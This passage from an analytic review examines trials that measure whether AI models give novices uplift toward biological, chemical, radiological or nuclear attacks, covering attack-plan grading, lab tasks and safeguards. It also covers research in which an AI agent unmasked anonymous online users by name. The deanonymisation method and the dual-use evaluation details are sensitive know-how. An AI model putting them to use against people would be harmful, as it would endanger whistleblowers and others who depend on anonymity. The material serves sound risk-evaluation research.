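The 28 criteria also apply only to automated question sets. For human uplift studies, McCaslin and colleagues offer preliminary advice, based on interviews with people who had run such studies. They recommend that researchers explain how they defined and recruited novices, what experience and training participants had with AI, which models and safeguards they used, how they dealt with cheating, and which effects their sample was too small to detect.

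Some of these details could help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving sensitive material to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and publishing a statement from that body in the report. In a trial of synthesis, the body could read the documents and confirm that none already contained the answer.

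## Trials that test plans and answers

In most trials of weapons-related uplift, participants write a plan for an attack or answer hard biology questions, without making anything. Experts score the plans or answers, or they are checked against an answer key. These trials cover only the information stage, so they are a poor guide to how many attacks would succeed. This matters less for information synthesis, which is part of that stage. A bigger problem is that the main trials weren't designed to separate combining documents from finding them, so the evidence about synthesis is mostly in the trials' details.

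### The early trials

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes a RAND trial in which 15 small teams played attackers planning a biological attack. In the main comparison, four teams of three had only the internet, and eight also had one of two AI models from the summer of 2023. Each person could spend up to 80 hours on the plan over seven weeks.

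Experts scored each plan's biology and operations separately on a nine-point scale. The researchers combined the two scores using the geometric mean, which is the square root of their product, so that a good operations score could not make up for a very poor biology score. One team scored 4.50 for operations and 1.25 for biology, which gave it 2.37 overall, compared with 2.88 under an ordinary average.

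Teams with a model averaged 3.30 and teams without one averaged 3.52. If the models made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this big 64% of the time (p = 0.64). But there were so few teams that the scores are compatible with anything from a loss of about 1.2 points to a gain of about 0.8. One of the models also refused many detailed questions, which sent its users back to the search engine, so the trial partly tested that model's safeguards.

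The best plan came from one of three extra teams. Its members knew a lot about language models but lacked the relevant background in biology or operations. Mouton and colleagues attribute the plan's good biology score to careful reading of scientific papers, not to the model, so the team members seem to have synthesised the information themselves. The other two extra teams knew little about biology or language models, and their plans came last and third from last even though they had a model. The experts didn't discuss the winning plan together as they did the other plans, whose scores fell by more than half a point on average after discussion, but taking half a point off the winning plan would only move it to second place. This is some evidence, from a single team, that combining public documents is valuable work that the models of 2023 couldn't do for people.

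OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports a trial with 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Half of each group had GPT-4 as well as the internet, and the rest had only the internet. On a ten-point accuracy scale, biologists with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher. Neither gain was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, though OpenAI notes that a single test of total accuracy would have been significant. Only the biologists had a version of the model that didn't refuse requests, so their larger gain may have had little to do with their expertise.

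One of OpenAI's measures, innovation, came close to testing information synthesis. The company looked at whether models gave people hard-to-find information or "synthesized information in a novel way", and it found no sign of either. OpenAI suggests that participants could rely on well-known techniques and did not need new ones. GPT-4 also had no web access in the trial, so it could not gather documents to combine.

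Walsh (2024), writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, warned that RAND's trial and another early study had too many limitations for their findings to be definitive. Models have improved so much since then that these results are now mainly of historical interest.

Anthropic's trial in 2025 was smaller but found a much larger effect. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. Anthropic chose the internet as its baseline because it is the easiest alternative to access. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, people with only basic internet resources scored 25% on average. People who also had Sonnet 4 scored 42%, and people who also had Opus 4 scored 63%. Anthropic reports these scores as 1.70 and 2.53 times the baseline.

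Anthropic had decided that a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable and that a ratio of 5 or more would create significant additional risk. But the control group scored 25%, so even perfect plans would have produced a ratio of only 4. The alternative criterion, apparently a gain of at least 80 points, could not be met either, because the control group was only 75 points short of a perfect score.

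The ratio was also very sensitive to how a handful of people scored without the model. Anthropic gives the control group's score a margin of 13 points either way. Opus 4's ratio would have been above 5 if the control group had scored 12%, the bottom of that range, and below 1.7 if it had scored 38%, the top.

Opus 4's ratio was within the range the company had called acceptable, but the company judged it too close to the limit to rule out the need for stronger safeguards. All the participants made errors that the graders considered critical, so a score of 63% doesn't mean that 63% of the plans, or any of them, would have worked.

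Few developers were running such trials at the time. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) lists a trial for only one of seven developers, Anthropic, but apparently doesn't count OpenAI's older work on GPT-4.

### Attack plans in four domains

The 2026 trial by Amazon and Nemesys Insights was far larger, and covered chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons as well as biological ones. Gupta and colleagues collected plans from 527 non-experts, some of whom had used an unnamed, unreleased model. A panel of 67 experts graded the plans without knowing who had used the model. The group sizes in the results add up to 531, but the difference of four is too small to affect the conclusions.

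Within each domain, Gupta and colleagues divided the participants into three groups.

| Group | First day, six hours | Second day, four hours |
|---|---|---|
| Crossover | Wrote a plan with a search engine | Revised the plan with the model |
| Control | Wrote a plan with a search engine | Did not take part |
| Treatment | Wrote a plan with the model | Did not take part |

To measure generative uplift, they compared the treatment group's plans with all the first-day plans written with a search engine (49 plans against 90 in biology). To measure revisionist uplift, they compared the crossover group's second-day plans with the same people's first-day plans.

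It is slightly unclear whether people with the model could also use a search engine. Gupta and colleagues write that people without the model had one "instead", which might mean that people with the model did not. If so, the trial tested whether the model was better than search, not how much it added to search. A model that is not much better than a search engine when used alone could still add a good deal to one.

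#### The decision rule

The experts scored each stage of a plan on measures such as accuracy, completeness and chance of success, and estimated the chance that the whole plan would work. A gain on one score was enough to establish material uplift if it was statistically significant and at least 10% of the scale for both generative and revisionist uplift. The significance test corrected for the number of comparisons.

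The correction is needed because testing many scores produces false positives. If a model has no effect and researchers make 20 comparisons, on average one will look significant at the 5% level by chance. Gupta and colleagues used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. With 20 comparisons, each would need a p-value below 0.25% to count as significant.

Requiring both generative and revisionist uplift could hide a real danger. Suppose novices can write a decent plan with a model but not with a search engine. That would be alarming even if the model did nothing to improve existing plans. In practice, the two kinds of uplift showed significant changes in opposite directions in at least one domain. A developer worried about people who start with nothing would have good reason to look at generative uplift alone.

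#### Expert-level work without material uplift

Experts also rated the instruction in the model-assisted work. To reach expert level, the instruction had to be as accurate, clear and deep as that of someone with a relevant doctorate and experience explaining technical subjects to beginners.

| Domain | Plans written or revised with the model | Rated expert-level or better | Material uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
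| Chemical | 90 | 69% | No |
| Biological | 94 | 19% | No |
| Radiological | 78 | 68% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 91 | 26% | No |

The chemical and radiological domains had almost the same share of expert-level ratings, but only the radiological plans met the rule for material uplift. Expert-level output therefore does not always mean uplift over search.

One reason is that the expert-level ratings have no comparison group, because experts gave them only to work that involved the model. The model's 69% for chemical plans would be unremarkable if 65% of plans written with a search engine would also have earned the rating, but worrying if only 10% would have. The other reason is that good instruction doesn't always lead to a good plan. A novice might misunderstand it, leave out the best parts or fail at a stage where the model gave no help.

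An expert-level score on a test of information synthesis would have the same weakness, unless evaluators also tested what people could do with the documents and a search engine.

Gupta and colleagues also assessed whether the assisted plans were reliable enough to be dangerous by comparing the experts' estimates of success with records of real plots. Experts gave the radiological plans an average 23% chance of releasing the weapon as intended, well above the threshold of 7%. They gave the chemical plans 11%, which was far below the chemical threshold of 55% but above the radiological one. The thresholds differ because 214 of 387 recorded chemical plots led to use of a weapon, compared with 3 of 42 radiological plots. Like the expert-level ratings, these estimates cover only model-assisted plans, so they don't measure uplift.

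The radiological result is a little hard to interpret because the written account describes significant generative uplift on technical scores but doesn't explain which score also met the conditions for revisionist uplift. Amazon responded to the result by adding training data aimed at the problem and updating its content moderation. When the researchers repeated the tests, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

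The failure to find material uplift in the other domains is good evidence against a very large effect on these plans, but not against a moderate one. Even without the correction for multiple comparisons, comparing 49 plans with 90 gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about half as big as the typical spread between plans. The correction lowers that chance. However, the crossover group's extra four hours should have made revisionist uplift easier to find.

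#### How much synthesis the plans required

Gupta and colleagues worry that models may help non-experts "transform dispersed information into a coherent plan of action". However, the design of their trial may have reduced how much of this synthesis participants had to do. The researchers told everyone the type of weapon and the target in advance, and provided a sample plan and a form that divided the task into stages, so all participants had a good idea of what questions to ask.

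The grading also made it harder to tell whether people had combined information well. Experts scored each stage as if all the earlier ones had succeeded, so a plan could score well on most measures even if its parts didn't fit together. Only the ratings of the whole plan could take that into account. The nuclear plans covered obtaining and moving material, so they don't show what people could learn about weapon design by combining public documents.

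A better test of synthesis would give participants a goal but no form to fill in, then ask the experts whether each stage was consistent with the rest. The results would be messier because some people would leave out whole stages, but preventing those omissions is one way a model might help.

### Questions with known answers

A trial by SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that tests AI models, found much larger effects. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments to work on eight sets of computer-based tasks relevant to biosecurity.

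Ten people, mostly from fields such as English, film and psychology, answered the written questions. They alternated between working with and without models, which helped to cancel out differences in ability. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program, and each typically did one long task, either with models or without. People without models could search the internet but had to avoid AI-written answers. People with models could use several leading ones from 2025, as well as a deep-research agent once an hour.

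Zhang and colleagues write that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). This wording is misleading because 4.16 is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose by 12 percentage points, from about 5% to about 17%, which makes it about 3.4 times as high. The odds of a right answer, meaning the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, rose roughly fourfold, from 5 ÷ 95 to 17 ÷ 83. The improvement is still big, and would be substantial even at the bottom of the confidence interval.

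#### Novices, experts and models alone

Novices with models did better than experts on three of the four question sets that experts also attempted. On a virology test, novices with models answered 27.7% of the questions correctly, experts 22.2%, and novices with only the internet 5.1%. Experts did better in molecular biology, scoring 32.5% against 25.3% for novices with models.

The comparison was not entirely fair to the experts, who couldn't use models and had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while novices had up to 90 minutes on these tests. The trial therefore shows that novices with models and plenty of time can outscore experts with less time and no models. That is still impressive, but it doesn't show that the novices match experts in general.

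Models often did even better without the novices. The best model alone scored 49.2% on the molecular biology test, almost twice the score of novices who could ask it for help. Some participants may have used a weaker model or overruled a good answer. This kind of trial can therefore underestimate what more skilful users would get from the same models.

People may also sometimes improve on what a model can do alone. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, novices with models scored 27.8%, while the best model alone scored 21.1%. But a few participants had found questions from the exam online, which may have helped them, and this weakens the evidence that people and models work well together.

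The novices were also bad at knowing when they were right. When people with models reported complete confidence, their answers were right only about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% for equally confident people without models. Someone following a real plan would have no answer key and would have to choose before knowing which parts were wrong.

On most task sets, the scores of people with models improved as they worked, while the scores of people without models hardly changed. This suggests that the models did more than speed up a search that would soon have succeeded anyway. But most of the written questions had a 90-minute limit, so the trial doesn't show what a determined person could find in several months.

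#### Finding information or combining it

Models gave no measurable benefit on one set of tasks, a long design problem in virology for which everyone received the most important scientific paper at the start. People without models scored 58.2% and people with them scored 53.4%, a difference that chance could easily explain.

Zhang and colleagues suspect that models made little difference because participants only had to interpret the paper, not find it. If they are right, much of the models' advantage on other tasks may have come from finding information, and a threshold for information synthesis would target the wrong ability.

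This evidence is far from conclusive. Only 15 people attempted the task, and the instructions left out a section they were supposed to answer. The models had to find the relevant literature themselves because nobody had given them the paper. Working from one paper is also different from combining several.

The participants' notes give mixed evidence on whether models help with synthesis. One person without a model wrote that "synthesizing the information is crucial" for a virology question, and expected that a model would have helped a lot. Another couldn't understand the sources she found and wanted a model to explain the terms. A third had models, but two of them gave conflicting answers, so she had more to reconcile and had to do outside research to decide between them.

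Zhang and colleagues asked participants who had access to AI models what kind of help had been most useful. Explaining concepts made up 35% of the answers, finding information 25%, and correcting errors only 12%. But the researchers also used AI models to label the written responses, and this analysis suggests that correcting major errors may explain the improvement better than explanations do. The estimate is very imprecise, with models raising the share of responses that involved such a correction by between 6 and 67 percentage points.

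Correcting an error may involve synthesis, for example if a model notices that a user's idea conflicts with two separate facts, or it may need only one remembered fact. The categories don't distinguish these cases, so they don't measure how much the models helped by combining information.

### Why the trials reached different results

Zhang and colleagues found large gains in biology, but Gupta and colleagues found no material uplift there. The type of task may explain part of the difference. On several of Zhang and colleagues' tests, participants had to select every true statement and no false ones, so a small hint could turn a score of zero into full marks. An attack plan earns partial credit at every stage, and a search engine may be enough to earn much of that credit. But the marking scheme can't be the whole explanation, because people with models still did better when Zhang and colleagues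 measured how close wrong answers were to the right ones.

The baselines also differed, although both control groups used ordinary search. Gupta and colleagues' biology participants had taken a relevant college course and had six hours to work on one plan. Most of the people who answered Zhang and colleagues' written questions came from unrelated subjects, and they usually had at most 90 minutes per question. A novice who can't understand a scientific paper has more to gain from a model than one who has already studied some biology.

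The trials also used different models. Participants in Zhang and colleagues' trial could compare answers from several of the best models of the time, while Gupta and colleagues tested a single model. If that model was weaker, the effect could be smaller even on identical tasks.

Different rules for what counts as uplift add to the confusion. Requiring a gain of at least 10% of the scale is a rough way to compare the other trials, using percentages calculated from the published scores.

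| Trial | Model | Gain as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| RAND | Two models from 2023 | −3% |
| OpenAI, students | GPT-4 | 3% |
| OpenAI, biologists | GPT-4 without refusals | Just under 10% |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4 | 17% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 | 38% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Several models from 2025 | 12% |

Only the newer models pass the 10% mark. However, none of these trials measured revisionist uplift, so none could satisfy Gupta and colleagues' whole rule. Their tasks also differed so much that the table is only weak evidence of a trend. Anthropic's results are easier to compare with one another, because the company repeated much the same trial with three models. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had a ratio of 1.53, a little below Sonnet 4 and well below Opus 4.

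Tests with known answers are becoming less useful as models improve. According to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, most public multiple-choice tests of biological risk have quickly become saturated, meaning that models score close to the maximum. The virology test in Zhang and colleagues' trial was an exception, but models have since improved on it too. *RSP Evaluations*, a set of notes on Anthropic's 2026 tests of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model scored 57.4% on it, against an expert baseline of 22.1%. The model alone scored about twice as high as Zhang and colleagues' novices did using 2025 models.

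Trials with people still leave more room for improvement. According to the same notes, participants in a virology trial made an average of 4.3 critical errors with Mythos Preview, 6.6 with Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 with the older Opus 4.5, and none produced a complete protocol. Since people did worse with Opus 4.6 than with its predecessor, a difference of one error may be mostly noise. The figures also don't show uplift over search, because they only compare models with one another. But counting critical errors has an advantage over counting right answers, because one critical error may ruin an otherwise excellent plan.

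## Trials that test laboratory work

A plan that graders rate highly can still fail in the laboratory. Few researchers have tested this directly, because such tests require a safe task, a supervised laboratory and participants who can spare the time. Two studies have compared novices using a model with novices using only the internet as they worked in a real laboratory.

### The Active Site trial

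The larger of the two trials took place in the summer of 2025 at Active Site, a non-profit research organisation in Massachusetts. Hong and colleagues gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used a harmless virus and were kept separate, so nobody carried one product from start to finish. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked.

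The design required participants to synthesise a good deal of information. The researchers stated the goal of each task but gave no protocol or equipment instructions. Participants had to work out a procedure from public sources, adapt it to their laboratory, and choose what they needed from an inventory that included irrelevant items. People who wrote attack plans for Gupta and colleagues had a form that divided the work into stages, but these novices had to identify the stages themselves.

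Participants worked in four-hour sessions, for up to 156 hours in all, and were not allowed to study the subject at home. They could read online forums but not post on them, and the researchers blocked email and messaging, so people without a model had nobody to ask when they got stuck. This probably made the models look more useful than they would be to someone with a knowledgeable friend.

The assessors did not know which participants had used a model. Before the trial began, the researchers registered their main measure, the share of participants who completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. They lowered the standard for producing the virus after the trial ended, but before they learned who was in which group.

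| Task | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes (warm-up) | 78% | 82% |
| Growing cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

People with models did slightly worse on the main measure than people without them. By contrast, in the study by Zhang and colleagues, novices working only at a computer were more than three times as accurate with models as without them.

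### Four people against five

The percentages in the last row represent four people out of 77 and five out of 76. If two more people with models had finished, the model group would have been ahead. The usual formula for the uncertainty of a difference between two shares gives a sense of how little such numbers can establish:

- Difference: 4/77 − 5/76 = 5.2% − 6.6% = −1.4 percentage points
- Standard error: √(0.052 × 0.948 / 77 + 0.066 × 0.934 / 76) ≈ 3.8 points
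- 95% interval: −1.4 ± 1.96 × 3.8, or about −9 to +6 points

This formula is unreliable when so few people succeed. Hong and colleagues used a better one and got a range of −9.9 to +6.9 percentage points. At the top of that range, about 13.5% of people with models would finish, roughly double the rate of people without them.

An exact calculation leads to the same conclusion. It takes the total of nine finishers as fixed and gives the probability of each split between the groups. If models made no difference, at least four of the nine would be in the model group 76% of the time, so the result is no evidence of a benefit. But if models doubled everyone's odds of finishing, the chance of seeing four or fewer would still be about 15%, and it would fall to about 2% only if models quadrupled the odds. The exact 95% interval for the odds ratio is roughly 0.15 to 3.8, even wider than the approximate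 methods suggest.

The trial was also unlikely to detect a doubling in the odds of success. Hong and colleagues calculate that, because so few people succeeded with only the internet, the trial had about a 36% chance of getting a significant result if models doubled the odds, and a 73% chance if models tripled them.

Before the results were known, experts in the subject and superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) expected 12% of people without models and 27% of people with them to finish. That gain of 15 percentage points is well above the top of the interval, but the trial can't rule out the corresponding ratio of 2.25. The forecasters clearly overestimated how many novices would succeed, but they may not have been far wrong about how much models multiply the success rate.

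According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift. The trial is decent evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not give novices that much help. A twofold uplift remains possible, and nobody has shown that it would be harmless.

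### Progress on the separate tasks

Because so few people finished all three core tasks, Hong and colleagues also decided, after seeing the data, to combine the results of all five tasks in a Bayesian model. The model estimates that access to AI multiplies success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42. If its assumptions are right, there is a 95% chance that the true figure lies between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval). The estimated chance of any benefit is 85.5%. For the core sequence, the estimate is 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

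The main assumption is that AI's effects on the five tasks are related, so results from growing cells, where more than half of the participants succeeded, can help estimate the effect on tasks where hardly anyone did. This is reasonable if a model helps in much the same way on every task. But participants got usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, while for assembling DNA the models often produced wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials, so an average effect across the two tasks may not describe either.

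The evidence of a benefit is also best for growing cells. People with models reached the goal about six days sooner on average and needed fewer attempts. They succeeded more often, but the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80% of those with models succeeded, against 63% of those without, a larger gap that was significant (p = 0.025). But the researchers tested four tasks without correcting for the number of tests, and looked only for an effect in the models' favour. With the correction Gupta and colleagues used in their trial, a p-value of 0.025 would not have been significant.

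People with models tended to get further even when they failed. Hong and colleagues divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and on 21 of them the model group had a higher completion rate than the group without models. The 22 comparisons are far from independent, because anyone who reaches a late step has usually completed the earlier ones, so this is weaker evidence than it seems. A separate analysis of how far each person got estimated an 81% to 96% chance that models helped, depending on the task.

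In the DNA task, people with models made their first request for materials earlier than people without models, but were no quicker to request the right ones. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, told the Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Anyone applying a threshold for information synthesis would have to count such answers as failures.

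Between the second and eighth weeks, participants who had models came to think the models were less helpful, while those without them became more convinced that models would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, which gives some support to those who stress tacit knowledge.

Hong and colleagues also report that people who used the models more did no better at growing cells. This isn't strong evidence that the models were useless, because the estimate is compatible with heavy users having nearly three times the odds of success, and people who were struggling may have asked more questions.

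### Bad advice or unskilled hands

The results of the DNA task originally seemed to suggest that practical skill was the main obstacle. Before doing any laboratory work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a small collection and decide how to join them. Of the 60 people with models who requested any materials, Hong and colleagues had counted 56 as requesting the right ones. Only 12 of those 56 succeeded, so the other 44 seemed to have known what to do but failed to do it.

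In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues, from SecureBio and RAND, published a reanalysis based on the participants' laboratory notebooks and their conversations with the models. Many of the 56 had requested several pieces, only some of them correct, and then used the wrong ones. The researchers therefore counted what each person had used in their last attempt.

| Stage of the DNA task | People with models |
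|---|---|
| Assigned to the group | 77 |
| Requested any materials | 60 |
| Requested the right pieces, perhaps among others | 56 |
| Used the right pieces in their last attempt | 33 |
| Also used the right method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Only 29 people followed a plan that could have worked. Counting only them, the success rate for the hands-on part rises from 21% (12 of 56) to 41% (12 of 29). Of the 48 people who requested materials and failed, 31 had a plan that could not have worked.

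Those 31 went wrong at a step that needed no manual skill. They had been given the sequence of every piece and of the finished product, and had to work out which pieces would fit together. The material did not state the answer, so the step required information synthesis. Some failures that people had blamed on a lack of hands-on experience were failures of synthesis by the models, the people using them, or both.

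This is some of the most relevant evidence for the argument about thresholds, because it shows a stage of laboratory work where combining information was a real obstacle that the models of the time did not remove. As a rough estimate, if a better model had given good plans to the 31 people with bad ones, and they had then succeeded at the same 41% rate, there would have been about 13 more successes. That would make 25 out of 77, or 32%, compared with the 18% who succeeded using only the internet.

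This is probably too optimistic. People who chose the right pieces may also have been more careful in the laboratory, in which case the others would have succeeded less often. Rodriguez and colleagues accept that nobody can know how many would have failed anyway, so they say the hands-on rate could be "as high as 41%".

Counting only the last attempt could also exaggerate the problem. Someone might have started with the right pieces, made a practical mistake, wrongly blamed the plan and switched to the wrong pieces. The reanalysis would count that person as having chosen badly, although their first mistake was a practical one. The notebooks might show how often this happened. The figures in the table are for people with models, so they don't show whether people with only a search engine chose badly more or less often.

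The reanalysis also does not show that practical skill is unimportant, since 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan still failed. The DNA task was simpler than it would be in reality, and participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory.

The synthesis involved was also specialised, since comparing long genetic sequences is not much like reconciling scattered documents. A model could improve at one without improving at the other. Hong and colleagues point out that newer AI tools built for biology make far fewer errors in sequence analysis. A general test of how well chatbots write research reports could miss both the 2025 weakness in sequence analysis and its disappearance. This is a reason to test for synthesis within biology rather than set a separate threshold for synthesis in general.

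### A pilot study at Los Alamos

The other laboratory study, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, was a much smaller pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American government laboratory. Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to get harmless bacteria to produce a protein. Five had the internet and OpenAI's o1 model, and were encouraged to use its deep-research mode. The other five had only the internet. The task took three days, and anyone who failed could try once more.

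| Outcome | Internet only | Internet and o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the task at the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Completed it within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Tests confirmed the protein | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The first row shows a threefold difference in the model's favour, but a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 26% of the time if the model had no effect. By the end, the number of people who had succeeded differed by one between the groups. If anything, this suggests that the model did more to help people succeed sooner than to help people who would otherwise have failed, but ten people are too few to show either effect.

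Experts also stepped in whenever someone was stuck, sometimes by helping them write a better prompt. This made it harder to tell what the participants and the model could have done without the experts. The researchers acknowledge that the task was a poor test of uplift because people without the model mostly managed it.

It was probably an even poorer test of synthesis. The procedure is common, and participants received everything they needed. They could also look up published protocols online, so a novice who found a good one had little information left to combine.

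The pilot's most useful findings are about how the model failed. In early sessions, a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak kept telling people to press a red button on machines that had none. Adapting general instructions to the equipment in front of someone is a form of synthesis, and the model guessed instead. The problem seemed to go away with o1, though people complained that reading its long answers slowed down the work.

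The researchers also recommend dividing a task into independent segments, so that a person who fails one can still attempt the next. This would have helped with the DNA task at Active Site. If the organisers had given the right pieces and method to everyone who chose wrongly, they could have measured practical skill in the whole group, and nobody would have needed to reconstruct it from notebooks a year later.

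### Whether newer models would do better

Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants in 2025. They compared how accurate the models' advice was on the choices the novices had faced. They also found that the older models handled badly written prompts much less well, which matters because novices are likely to write such prompts. Torres had similarly observed months earlier that newer models seemed less prone to inventing plausible but wrong sequences.

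The researchers conclude that future trials could find greater uplift. That seems likely for the DNA task, but it is still a prediction, because no new group of novices used the 2026 models in a laboratory for this comparison. Novices can still mishandle good advice, and better advice on choosing pieces of DNA would not help much with producing the virus, which fewer than a fifth of the model group had managed.

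No laboratory trial of novices using models from 2026 appears to have been published. Active Site planned a follow-up for later in the year, according to the Hindustan Times. Torres also said that the field lacks good data on whether AI most helps people with laboratory experience or people who are especially good at using AI. Neither laboratory study can resolve this, since both recruited people with little or no experience.

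These trials are slow partly because they are hard to staff. In a post about lessons from the Active Site trial, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, puts the cost at $1.9 million, similar to some leading sets of biology questions. Finding people who could run the trial was harder than funding it, and the trial took a team of four more than a year. Developers released four new leading models during the trial.

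The post, by one of the trial's organisers, proposes running such trials about twice a year, with several models in each, and using the results to check the quicker tests that developers run on every release. Later trials will be more informative because the first showed roughly how often novices succeed with only the internet. Adding a model to a trial is fairly cheap once the participants are in place.

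That schedule would suit a developer that can tighten a model's restrictions after release, but not one that publishes the model's weights, since it could not take them back if a trial later showed a large uplift. METR also advises developers to build and test safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because good classifiers take months to develop.

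## Harm from combining personal information

Working out the name behind an anonymous online account may be harmful in itself if the account belongs to a whistleblower or a person hiding from a violent former partner. The name is also often all that a stalker or fraudster needs to act. Making a weapon requires tacit knowledge and scarce materials, which are good reasons to doubt that a model's help is enough, but they hardly matter here. This makes personal information the clearest case for the argument that combining public information creates danger.

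Facts that look harmless individually can identify a person when combined. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites a well-known finding that zip code, date of birth and gender are together enough to single out 87% of people in the United States, although thousands of people typically share any one of these.

### Practical obscurity

American law has protected some compilations of public facts since a case that began in 1979. A CBS News correspondent and the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, a journalists' group, had asked for the FBI's criminal records on several brothers, and sued when the FBI withheld some of the records. These records, known as rap sheets, list a person's arrests, charges, convictions and time in prison. FIRE's *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press* explains that the FBI compiles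 rap sheets on millions of people using information from law enforcement agencies around the country. The Reporters Committee recounts that the FBI released the brothers' files as they died but refused to release the last living brother's file.

In 1989, the Supreme Court unanimously ruled that the FBI could withhold private citizens' rap sheets, in a decision that the U.S. Department of Justice's *Reporters Committee Decided Broadly* (1989) called strikingly broad. Much of what a rap sheet contains is already public in police blotters or courthouse files. But a stranger would have had to search courthouses and police stations across the country to put it together, and the Court thought this difficulty gave the person some privacy worth protecting. The Society of American Archivists traces the term "practical obscurity" to this ruling. The Court exempted private citizens' rap sheets as a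 category because it considered the privacy interest so strong and the public interest in disclosure so weak.

Courts later applied similar reasoning to long-term tracking. In 2010 a federal appeals court held that tracking a suspect's car by GPS for four weeks was a search, because a person's movements taken together reveal far more than any single trip. The Supreme Court upheld the result on narrower grounds, and in 2018 it ruled that police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of a phone's past location records.

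The ruling on rap sheets is good evidence that a compilation can harm someone even when each entry is public. It is less direct evidence about synthesis, since a rap sheet only aggregates records. Identifying the person behind an anonymous account is synthesis if no source states the connection.

Practical obscurity also depends entirely on how much work a search takes. The 1989 decision limits what the government must hand over, but it doesn't stop anyone else from collecting the same facts. If a model makes the search easy, the protection disappears without any change in the law.

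### From guessing traits to finding names

Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, gave an early warning that this might happen. They found that language models could infer personal attributes, including location, occupation and income, from ordinary text, and that neither anonymising the text nor training the models to behave well was an effective defence. As Lermen and colleagues summarise it, the models didn't necessarily notice more than a skilled human investigator would, but they made the work cheaper. Those models are now long out of date, and knowing that someone is a well-paid dentist in Ohio is not enough to identify her.

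Lermen and colleagues tested whether models could identify people by name. They took 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had linked to their LinkedIn pages. The researchers removed the links and other direct identifiers, then asked an AI agent with web search to identify each person. It got 226 right (67%) and 25 wrong, and gave no answer for nearly all the others. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

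These people were probably easier to find than most, since people who link to their LinkedIn pages are not trying to stay anonymous. The researchers therefore also tested the agent on interviews with scientists, which Anthropic had published partly redacted. Of 33 scientists who had discussed their past research, the agent appears to have identified nine correctly and two wrongly. The researchers had to judge the matches by hand, so they couldn't be certain of either number.

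Neither test had a human comparison group. Lermen and colleagues say that the same work could take a dedicated investigator hours, which is plausible, but they didn't time anyone doing it. The tests therefore don't show that the agent can find people a determined investigator would miss.

### Separating the search from the reasoning

A third experiment did have a measured baseline. Lermen and colleagues took 987 LinkedIn profiles and tried to find each person's account among about 89,000 Hacker News users. They compared their system with an adapted version of an algorithm that researchers had used to link anonymous Netflix ratings to public film reviews. The system could leave a profile unmatched when its confidence was low, so the table gives the share of people it found at two levels of reliability.

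| Method | Found, with 90% of answers right | Found, with 99% of answers right |
|---|---|---|
| Older algorithm | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Search for the most similar account | 26% | 4% |
| Search, then a model compares the candidates | 54% | 45% |

The older algorithm is a weak baseline because it needs structured data, such as film ratings, and was unlikely to do well with people's rambling comments about their work. The difference between the second and third rows is more informative because it comes close to separating retrieval from synthesis, which the main biology trials did not do. Search alone produced plausible candidates but could rarely identify the right one with near certainty. A model that weighed the clues together found about ten times as many people at the stricter level. The separation is imperfect because the search step also relied on summaries written by a model.

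Another of their tests suggests that people become easier to identify as they share more details. The researchers matched Reddit users across different film forums, and 90% of the matches they made were correct. They found 3% of the people who had mentioned only one film in both places and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

Models can't reliably identify people from every kind of text. Lermen and colleagues cite a study in which even the best models struggled to do so from court decisions that the courts had anonymised.

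### Naming an author from one text

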